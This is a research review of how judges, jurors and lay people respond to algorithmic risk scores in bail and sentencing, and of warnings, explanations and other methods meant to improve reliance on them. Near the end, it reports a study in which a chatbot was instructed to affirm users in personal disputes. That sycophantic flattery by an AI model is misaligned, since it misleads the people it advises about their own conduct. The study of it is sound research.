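The cleanest measurement comes from a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. In a random half of first hearings, the court commissioner, who decides bail in that county, and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. In the other half, nobody did. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail.

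*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for 1,891 early cases. The table, based on these counts, shows how often the commissioner imposed cash bail.

| Tool's recommendation | Commissioner did not see it | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
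| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation hardly changed the overall rate of cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reported little overall impact. The judge saw the recommendation in one half of the same cases but not the other, and they counted 705 signature bonds in each half. But seeing the recommendation made cash bail about 8 percentage points more likely when the tool recommended it and about 3 points less likely when it did not, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

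In these counts, the bail decision matched the PSA's recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when the commissioner had seen it and 70 percent when the commissioner had not. Only the difference, 5.6 points, measures reliance. If a warning had removed the tool's influence completely, it would have changed about one bail decision in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that is the rate for decisions made without seeing it.

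Seeing the tool's output reduced the commissioner's disagreements with it by about 19 percent. In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, seeing the advice reduced lay participants' disagreement with their tool by about 20 percent. The tasks were too different to draw much from this similarity, but the results give no reason to think that officials deciding real cases rely on a tool far more than lay people do.

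The full trial confirmed that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 58 percent got a signature bond without the tool and 45 percent got one with it. Most of the others got cash bail of $500 or less.

These changes had no measurable effect on what defendants did next. Police arrested 28 percent of defendants for a new offence when the commissioner had the PSA and 27 percent when the commissioner did not. The tool also made no significant difference to missed court dates or days in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial a null result, which is right about these outcomes, but the PSA did change the commissioner's decisions.

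Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail decisions may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If either explanation is right, a warning that made commissioners ignore the PSA would have barely affected public safety, and the economists' worry about under-reliance matters little in a court like that.

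### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia abolished parole in 1994. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, the state adopted risk assessment at sentencing to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, because violent offenders would now stay there longer. Nonviolent offenders who score below a cutoff are recommended for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

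*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below and just above the cutoff for recommending diversion, who should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

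As in Dane County, judges gave less prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high ones, so the tool changed neither the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders nor the average length of their sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests they did not find them useful. In the later version, published in an economics journal, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

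Some judges hardly use the scores. Dasha Pruss interviewed judges in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that they ignored the state's sentencing tool. Albright cites this work in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) as an example of "decoupling", a gap between the expected and the actual use of an algorithm. A warning about a tool's limits would make no difference to judges who already ignore the tool.

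Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which courts that adopted a tool incarcerated fewer people. The combined odds ratio was 0.63, which means that a court that used to incarcerate 50 percent of defendants would incarcerate 39 percent. They call this reduction small, but it is substantial. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a tool to reduce its jail population often makes other changes at the same time, and the effect measured by a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of those changes.

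### Recommendations that take the blame

In Kentucky, a new recommendation changed the decisions of judges who could already learn the risk levels behind it. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge soon after an arrest and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The level came from a checklist of twelve questions worth up to 24 points. A new law then recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason such as "flight risk".

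About 90 percent of defendants had a low or moderate risk level, but judges had been releasing only about a third of them without money bail. Albright found that after the law took effect, this rate rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent, relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. This increase probably overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may not have done before.

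Albright therefore looked more closely at the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The recommendation covered defendants with 13 points but not those with 14.

- After the law, crossing from high to moderate raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 points. Some of this came from the change of label, and some from the fact that more of the high-risk group had felony records.
- Before the law, the same step already made a difference of 6.5 points, with no recommendation involved. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
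- Some of the 6.2 points could still come from judges who had started to look at the levels. To estimate how many, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases.
- Allowing for the other 20 percent gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 points.

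Among defendants just above the line, judges released only about 16 percent without money bail. The recommendation raised lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent, or five or six more defendants in every hundred. This is close to the effect in Dane County, where the recommendation changed decisions by 5.6 percentage points. The two studies seem to conflict partly because one result is expressed as a percentage of a low starting rate and the other in percentage points.

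The effect was larger for defendants whose scores were further from the cutoff. Among people arrested for a misdemeanour who scored zero on the checklist, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about them.

If the recommendation did not change the forecast, Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame judges face for mistakes. Judges are blamed for mistaken releases because only those mistakes come to light. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 case in which a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 spent 83 days in jail before trial, and no record could ever show whether that was necessary. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

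A recommendation to release a defendant could change a judge's decision without changing the forecast of what the defendant will do. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that money bail would leave a defendant in jail, and counts this as a loss of 2. The expected loss from setting bail is 1. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance the defendant would get into trouble after release, and that the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 8. The expected loss from release is 1.6, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame by half, the expected loss from release falls to 0.8, and the judge releases the defendant.

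The incentive can also work against defendants. A judge who releases someone despite a recommendation for bail takes on more blame than one who had no recommendation. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Evidence from Virginia offers some support for this explanation. For sex offenders, the state's tool could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, but incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political protection for lenient sentences. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

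Neither study measured blame directly. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. Overriding it also took a little effort. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have some reason not to leave, and that reason could be fear of blame, respect for the law or the effort of overriding. Albright's data rule out the possibility that the recommendation worked only by informing judges, but they cannot distinguish fear of blame from respect for the law.

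*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen 2019) reports that an earlier evaluation of the same law found a smaller effect. The share of defendants released without money bail rose only to 35 percent and then drifted back down. Part of the difference may come from which defendants were in the data. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have left fewer of the defendants who were easiest to release. Albright excluded such offences from both periods. The tool's influence also faded in Virginia, so a recommendation may have its greatest effect when it is new.

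### Whether judges override the right cases

Judges who often override a tool may still be using it well, because they may know things about a defendant that the tool does not. Angelova and colleagues tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges see a recommendation to release or detain. Like judges elsewhere, they respond to the recommendation, and release rates fall sharply at the score where it changes from release to detain. They also override it often, for defendants with both low and high scores.

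Most of the judges would do better not to override the algorithm. Compared with what the algorithm would achieve at the same release rate, overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

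The better judges differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked, not in how often they overrode it or for which scores. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which are better predictors. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence while on release. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones put more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and money.

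It would be hard to send a warning only to the judges who need it, because the better judges and the others had similar political affiliations and years of experience. The only notable difference in background was that fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the study covered only 62 judges, so the better group may have been about six people.

In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have led to more errors than letting the commissioner decide, with or without the tool. This is partly because the recommendations were stricter than the commissioner's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of the early cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25 percent, so following its recommendations would have required cash bail from more people who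 would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Unlike Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. With the same forecasts, the PSA might have compared better under a different local policy for turning scores into recommendations.

Lay people are no better than most judges at telling when to trust a tool. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen recruited 554 people online and asked each of them to estimate the risk that 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. One of the study's two groups, the comparison group, did not see the tool's estimate. People who saw it still predicted less accurately than the tool. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

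*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second set of experiments, on bail and bank loans, in which Green and Chen varied how people saw the estimate and what they had to do with it. Almost every version made predictions more accurate, but participants in none of them relied more on the tool when it performed well and less when it performed badly. The lay participants in the 2019 experiment were no more selective about when they relied on the tool.

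These accuracy measures would also miss the effect in Green and Chen's 2020 experiment, where people who saw a score gave risk more weight. A judge who did the same could estimate risk accurately and still give it too much weight when sentencing.

### Young defendants, women and black defendants

Judges override some scores because of their views about punishment, not risk. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In Virginia, the tool raised the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12 percent, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent if judges had followed every recommendation.

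By a simple count, these judges under-relied on the tool, but they had a legally accepted reason. Stevenson and Doleac argue that economists may have mistaken this sort of leniency for bad forecasting. Some simulations show an algorithm cutting crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, but they assume it may use age as freely as any other fact. This objection is weaker against the results of Angelova and colleagues. They studied bail, where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, and found much the same pattern in different age groups.

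Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that Virginia's tool widened the sentencing gap between black and white defendants statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. The gap did widen in the courts that used the tool most, where a low-risk score led to the most leniency. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a black defendant with the same score.

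Green and Chen found a similar double standard among their online participants. When the tool's estimate was higher than what participants would have predicted without it, it influenced their predictions 25.9 percent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. When participants deviated from the tool's estimate, they were also 36.4 percent more likely to go above it if the defendant was black.

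The full trial in Dane County found no significant change in its measures of racial fairness. The early data suggested that the PSA might affect men and women differently. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 79 percent of women got a signature bond without the PSA and 84 percent got one with it. For men, the shares were 74 and 72 percent. Nearly all of the change for women came from 154 non-white women, so few that it could be due to chance. Raji and Liu also found that the trial's estimates for this group were the most sensitive to how the experiment assigned scores.

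### What a uniform warning would undo

A warning that reduced the influence of every score would move decisions back towards what the same judges would have done with no tool. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the tool had changed. If a warning cut the influence by half, the studies suggest roughly the following results:

| Court | Likely effect of halving the tool's influence |
|---|---|
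| Kentucky, bail | Up to 7 or 8 more low- and moderate-risk defendants in every hundred would face money bail |
| Dane County, bail | Cash bail would fall by about 4 points where the PSA recommends it and rise by about 2 where it does not, with no visible change in crime |
| Virginia, sentencing | Nonviolent offenders just inside the diversion cutoff would be about 3 points more likely to go to jail or prison, and the young would lose half of their 4-point disadvantage |
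| Pennsylvania, sentencing | Almost nothing would change, because judges already ignore the tool |

In the mid-Atlantic city, the effect of a warning would depend on which judges read it. If it made every judge override the tool a quarter more often, with no more skill than before, misconduct would rise by about another 0.6 points. Decisions would improve among the few judges who use their own information well but get worse among the far larger number who don't. The economists' objection holds here because the tool is better than most of the judges who overrule it.

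The effect on racial disparities is harder to predict, because judges may not apply a warning evenly. Suppose a high score adds 12 months to a sentence whenever the judge acts on it, and judges act on it for 60 percent of white defendants and 80 percent of black defendants. A high score then adds an average of 7.2 months for white defendants and 9.6 for black defendants, a gap of 2.4 months. A warning that halved both percentages would also halve the gap, to 1.2 months. But if judges applied the warning mainly to white defendants, and acted on 30 percent of their high scores and 70 percent of black defendants', the gap would double to 4.8 months. Sentences would still be shorter for both groups, so researchers who measured only average reliance would consider the warning a success.

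The online experiments raise the same concern. A warning that made people rely less on the tool would reduce the extra amount by which it raises their estimates of black defendants' risk. But it would also lead people to depart from the tool more often, and participants who did so tended to raise those estimates further. The Loomis warning might counteract this because it cautions that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. Neither the field studies nor Green and Chen's experiments tested such a caution.

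A warning could also change who takes the blame. A Kentucky judge who follows a recommendation to release can cite that recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. If the file also listed reasons to distrust the tool, critics could ask why the judge had followed it, and setting bail would again be the safer choice for the judge. The same list would protect a judge who released someone despite a high score. Because 90 percent of Kentucky defendants are rated low or moderate risk, a warning there would mostly take away protection for lenient decisions. It would mostly add protection for them in a court where the tool usually recommends detention.

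Sentencing judges in Wisconsin get less of this protection, because COMPAS gives them a score but no recommended sentence to point to, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin requires them to justify the sentence on other grounds. If Albright's explanation is right, they have less reason than Kentucky's bail judges to follow the tool for self-protection. A high score could still lead them to impose a longer sentence, because a lenient one would look reckless if the person reoffended.

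## Other ways of telling people where a tool fails

The Loomis warning is the same for every defendant, and in the 2021 experiment it did not help people tell which defendants would reoffend. People may be bad at using warnings, or they may need one that tells them when to be careful. Researchers have tried several more specific methods, mostly on lay people and often in tasks unrelated to law.

### New Jersey's instruction on eyewitnesses

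Jurors face a similar problem with eyewitnesses, who can be persuasive but wrong. In July 2012 the New Jersey courts issued a new instruction for judges to read to juries. It explains that memory does not work like a video recording and lists circumstances that make an identification less reliable. For example, a photo line-up should contain at least six pictures, and an officer who knows which one shows the suspect may reveal this to the witness. The instruction is far more specific than the Loomis warning, so jurors can check each point against what happened in the case.

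Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested New Jersey's instruction on 335 people from an online labour market in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. Each person watched a murder trial, shortened to 30 to 40 minutes, that depended on a witness who had picked the defendant from photographs. In the strong-evidence version, the police had shown her eight photos, told her the culprit might not be among them and used an officer who did not know which man was the suspect. In the weak-evidence version, they had shown her five photos, asked leading questions and used an officer who knew which man was the suspect and gave her encouraging feedback after she chose. The judge then read either New Jersey's instruction or a much shorter one modelled on Florida's.

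With the short instruction, 23 percent of jurors convicted on the weak evidence and 26 percent on the strong. With New Jersey's instruction, 9 percent convicted on the weak evidence and 12 percent on the strong. Jurors given New Jersey's instruction were more sceptical, convicting less than half as often, but they were no more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, since the difference between weak and strong stayed at 3 points.

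The same distinction applies to advice from a risk tool. Let *a* be the share of right advice that people follow, and *b* the share of wrong advice they follow. General scepticism lowers both, while sensitivity widens the gap, *a* − *b*. A warning that lowers *a* from 60 to 40 percent and *b* from 50 to 30 percent makes people more sceptical but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Papailiou and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with mock jurors. Edith Greene tested the *Telfaire* instruction, a more general caution from the 1970s that many US courts still use. Pawlenko and colleagues showed some of their 293 students a 24-slide presentation on what makes an identification reliable.

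| What jurors received | Convicted on weak evidence | Convicted on strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues: short instruction | 23% | 26% |
| Papailiou and colleagues: New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% |
| Greene: no special instruction | 3% | 41% |
| Greene: *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: slides | 16% | 55% |

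In Greene's experiment, jurors could tell strong evidence from weak without the instruction, but those who heard it treated the two almost alike. Students who saw the slides, by contrast, trusted the weak identification less and the strong one more, so it is possible to teach people about unreliable evidence without making them distrust all of it. However, the students read a short written case instead of watching a trial, and it is unclear who would present such slides in a real court.

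The New Jersey experiment could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. With about 80 people in each group, the change in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The experiment would probably have detected a gain as large as the one from the slides, about 39 points.

This result makes it harder to blame the Loomis warning's problems on vagueness alone. New Jersey's instruction gave jurors a specific minimum of six photos for a line-up, but those who saw five did not discount the evidence any more than those who saw eight. One possible reason is that the judge read the instruction at the end of the trial, when jurors had to remember how the police had run the line-up.

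### Uncertainty about one person

A tool could also show how uncertain its score is for each defendant. Instead of a COMPAS score of 6, the judge might see a range from 4 to 8, or a note that another equally good model gives a 3. The judge could then give less weight to the uncertain scores without discounting the rest.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a selective US university in which two good models often disagreed. The researchers built both models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one using a single year of past decisions and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. They disagreed most often in the middle of the scale. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score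 from one model, chosen at random.

Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions barely depended on which score the officers saw. That is reasonable for the average applicant, but the margin of error includes an increase of about 1.1 points, which would raise a 4 percent chance of admission by more than a quarter.

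The officers never saw any measure of uncertainty, so the trial can't show whether seeing one would have helped. It does suggest that telling officers a score was arbitrary might have changed few decisions, because the scores may have had little influence anyway. Courts may differ, because the university's scores predicted its own past choices and officers used them partly to decide which files to read first.

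Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, showed people uncertainty in an experiment with 400 participants. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that generates text. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The logic questions need no knowledge of law, so neither task is a legal one. Participants answered each question, read the advice and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers made sure the advice was wrong about half the time.

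One group saw the model's words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37 percent, and in pink if the probability was between 37 and 61 percent. Another group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer, and a third saw a disclaimer. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| What people saw | Followed right advice (*a*) | Followed wrong advice (*b*) | Gap |
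|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Highlighting made people follow wrong advice significantly less often. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. This looks more like the scepticism of the New Jersey jurors than better judgement. In the jar task, highlighting reduced the share of people who fully adopted a helpful estimate from 47 to 30 percent.

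These results are only weak evidence against showing uncertainty in court. A language model's choice of words can be uncertain even when its answer isn't, and nobody told the participants that the colours reflected word choice. A range around a risk score would show the uncertainty about the defendant's risk, which a judge needs to know.

### Disclaimers on advice from language models

The simplest method in that experiment was the most successful. It ended every piece of advice with the same reminder to verify the information because the model might lack the full context. On the logic questions, people who saw this disclaimer followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. Neither change was clearly significant on its own, but the ratio of *a* to *b*, Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, rose significantly from 1.17 to 1.62. Following wrong advice also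 raised these people's confidence less than following right advice did.

The disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio for the jars. The share of people who fully adopted an unhelpful estimate fell from 32 to 21 percent, but the share who fully adopted a helpful one also fell, from 47 to 39 percent. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio twelve times across their methods, tasks and definitions of reliance, and found one significant improvement. If none of the methods had worked and the comparisons had been independent, the chance of at least one such result would have been 46 percent.

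The ratio can also make general scepticism look like an improvement. New Jersey's instruction left the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak evidence at 3 points, but it raised their ratio from 1.13 to 1.33 because both conviction rates fell. That does not explain the result for the logic questions, where the gap also widened.

If the disclaimer's effect is real, it may depend on the task. Someone told to verify an answer to a logic question can reread the question and look for a flaw. A judge can't check a forecast this way, so the same advice may have no effect in court.

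Two experiments from 2026, neither on a legal task, had different results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot tended to take their side, and for some of these it also described the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt they had been or whether they intended to make amends. Similarly, in 2021 the Wisconsin warning changed beliefs but not bail decisions.

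In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, telling people that a chatbot would try to persuade them made it less persuasive. The experiment had three groups of about 500 people, who saw this disclosure, a label saying that the chatbot was AI, or neither. The label added little, since 98 percent of people who saw neither knew they were talking to a chatbot. The disclosure told people about a motive they might not have noticed. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that tries to change their minds than one that agrees with them. But a chatbot can also persuade people with sound arguments, so a drop in persuasion does not show that they judged the arguments better.

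Repetition may also weaken the Loomis warning, which Wisconsin judges see in report after report. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people disliked vague, repeated statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred prompts to double-check the result. The survey found only what people prefer, and they might still ignore that wording. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

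### Showing people where a tool has been wrong

A notice could describe the kinds of cases in which a tool tends to fail. For example, it might tell judges that the violence score has been too high for young people with no violent offence on record, and by how much. Judges would then know which scores to discount. New Jersey's instruction and the slides both describe when eyewitnesses tend to err, but only the slides improved sensitivity.

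The closest test with a risk tool used examples instead of descriptions. For the thesis *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025), 240 lay people in five European countries estimated how likely former prisoners were to be arrested for a new violent crime within two years. They first practised on five profiles without advice, then saw their own answers next to the tool's. Half of them also saw what had happened in each case. They all then judged 15 more profiles with the tool's help. Depending on the group, the tool was right 95, 50 or 5 percent of the time. Another 240 people did a similar exercise, deciding whether two photos showed the same person.

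The table shows how much accuracy on the harder cases changed after people saw the tool's advice. It compares a group that practised and saw the true answers with a group from an earlier experiment that had no practice.

| Task | Practice | Tool right 5% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (legal) | None | −15 points | +4 points |
| Reoffending (legal) | With true outcomes | −8 points | +6 points |
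| Matching faces (not legal) | None | −14 points | +7 points |
| Matching faces (not legal) | With true answers | −4 points | +14 points |

After practice, the bad tool did less harm and the good tool helped more, as we would expect if people were relying on them appropriately. Estévez Almenzar found that practice significantly changed the effect of the tool's accuracy in the face task, but not in the reoffending task. In the easier reoffending cases, practice hardly reduced the harm from the bad tool, and people gained nothing from the good one. Each group had only 20 people, so the individual figures are rough.

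Another limitation is that practice taught people whether to trust the tool in general, while a judge needs to know which of its predictions to doubt. Five examples are enough to show that a tool is nearly always wrong, but no court would use such a tool. A tool with 65 percent accuracy would get about three of the five right, and one that guessed at random would get two or three, so people couldn't reliably tell them apart from five examples.

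The same thesis tested a warning that appeared only when the tool had changed and didn't say whether it had become better or worse. Some people used a tool that started out accurate and became worse, and some of them received this warning. On easy pairs of faces, people's accuracy fell by 4 points after advice if they had not received the warning and by 1 point if they had. The warning had no such benefit when people predicted reoffending, perhaps because they had never noticed that the tool was good at first.

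Courts would need a record of a tool's past errors to describe where it fails or to offer practice cases. Wisconsin had no such record when its Supreme Court wrote the warning.

### Explanations that judges set aside

An explanation shows how a tool reached a particular result, rather than describing the tool's record. One common type, the counterfactual explanation, shows which small change in the facts would have changed the result. For example, a judge might read that the PSA would have recommended stricter conditions if the defendant had missed one more court date. If a single fact makes that much difference, the judge has reason to check it or to trust the recommendation less.

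Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactual explanations on eight sitting judges in two US states whose courts use the PSA. Each judge thought aloud over a video call while deciding cases with invented defendants, first with the PSA's recommendation and then with the explanations as well. The legal task and the use of sitting judges make the study relevant here, though each judge completed only four or five cases on average.

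All eight judges at first misread the counterfactual explanations, thinking the defendant's record had changed. Some asked what the new pending charge was. In a real case, this mistake could lead a judge to jail someone over a conviction that never happened. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges a longer, interactive introduction. Nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still did not use it.

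Eight judges are too few to measure how common this reaction is, but it is unlikely to be rare. If only half of all judges reacted this way, the chance that all eight in a random sample would do so is less than 1 in 200. Yacoby and colleagues attribute the reaction to the judges' legal training. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what a formula would have produced for a defendant with a different past.

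One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a small change to a fact moved the recommendation a long way, this judge would question the PSA and might ask the lawyers more about that fact. Another judge already allowed for uncertainty in a rough way, by accepting recommendations at either end of the scale and examining the individual risk factors when the score was in the middle.

Explanations can also make people trust wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer non-legal factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both the right and the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also cited sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation may only make an answer sound better unless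 it gives readers something to check, such as a source or a contradiction.

### Deciding before seeing the score

A court could require judges to write down a provisional decision before they see the risk score. The score could not anchor that decision, and any disagreement with the tool would be obvious. In *Believing or doubting*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) considers this one of the best arrangements for preserving independent judgement. Its drawback is that people may not want to change a decision they have already made, although that reluctance does not seem to explain the unchanged bail decisions in 2021.

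In Green and Chen's experiments on bail, lay participants made the most accurate predictions when they first predicted a defendant's risk alone and then saw the tool's estimate. Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the data in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. The participant's first prediction was more accurate than the tool's in 36 percent of cases, but in about a third of those, the participant made it worse after seeing the tool's estimate. Even when participants predicted first, they couldn't reliably tell when to ignore the tool.

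The first decision may also become less independent over time. In a new experiment with 1,096 lay people, Noti and Chen used a tool that never predicted a risk of zero. People who worked alone predicted zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw the tool's estimate after every prediction almost stopped predicting zero, even in the answers they gave before seeing the estimate. Estévez Almenzar similarly found that, as a reoffending prediction task went on, people with the bad tool fell behind people with the good one, even in the answers they gave before seeing any advice. A judge who has read COMPAS scores for years may therefore have picked up some of the tool's tendencies before opening the next report.

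### Showing advice only where it is likely to help

If people can't tell which advice to follow, software could choose for them. Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 predictions by lay people in an earlier experiment. It used the facts about the defendant, the tool's risk estimate and the participant's own first prediction, and showed the estimate only when the estimate was likely to be more accurate than the participant's prediction.

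The researchers compared this method with four others. Some participants never saw the tool's estimate, some saw it after every prediction and some saw it at random. The last group saw it exactly when it was more accurate than their own prediction, which requires the researchers to already know the outcome. The table converts the published error rates into approximate numbers for 1,000 defendants, of whom 326 break the terms of their release. A prediction above 30 percent counts as high risk.

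| When people saw the tool's estimate | Harmless people rated high risk | Violators rated low risk | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 355 | 118 | 473 |
| After every prediction | 256 | 136 | 392 |
| At random | 265 | 142 | 407 |
| When the model expected it to help | 154 | 168 | 322 |
| When it really was more accurate | 132 | 122 | 254 |

Selective advice led to fewer errors overall than constant advice. It spared about 102 harmless people a high rating but missed about 32 more violators. A court that considers a missed violator more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer to show the estimate every time.

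People also followed selective advice more often. When their own prediction differed from the tool's, they adopted the tool's exact estimate in 74 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent among people who saw it every time. Part of the reason may be that the advice was rare, because people who saw it at random adopted it 68 percent of the time. But the random group made slightly more errors than people who always saw the advice. Withholding some advice can therefore make people trust the rest more, even if the software withholds the wrong advice.

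Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found a more mixed response in a preregistered experiment on personal finance rather than law. They told some of their 455 participants that an AI adviser would give advice only when it was likely to be useful, and then withheld its advice at random on two of eight questions. Among people who considered themselves experts, this raised acceptance of later advice from 38 to 53 percent. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73 to 68 percent, which could be due to chance. Judges may respond more like the self-rated experts.

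The adviser in that experiment was never wrong, so the results cannot show whether the experts would also have accepted bad advice more often. The measure of acceptance also included people who switched between two equally good options, but an exploratory analysis suggests that the experts did accept more advice that improved their decisions.

Courts would find Noti and Chen's method hard to adopt. Judges would have to enter a risk estimate for every defendant, and the software would need to be trained on many of these estimates, since judges' mistakes may differ from those of lay people. If the software hid a low score, the defendant could lose a good argument for release.

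### Which methods made people more selective

No method has yet made judges better at telling when a risk tool is wrong. The only one that researchers have tried on judges, counterfactual explanations, did not change their decisions. Among lay people in legal tasks, the slides about eyewitnesses produced the clearest improvement, because students convicted more often when the evidence was strong and less often when it was weak. Noti and Chen's selective advice also reduced errors in bail predictions, but the software chose when to give the advice. Sources, the chatbot disclaimer and practice with true answers have shown benefits mainly in tasks outside the law.

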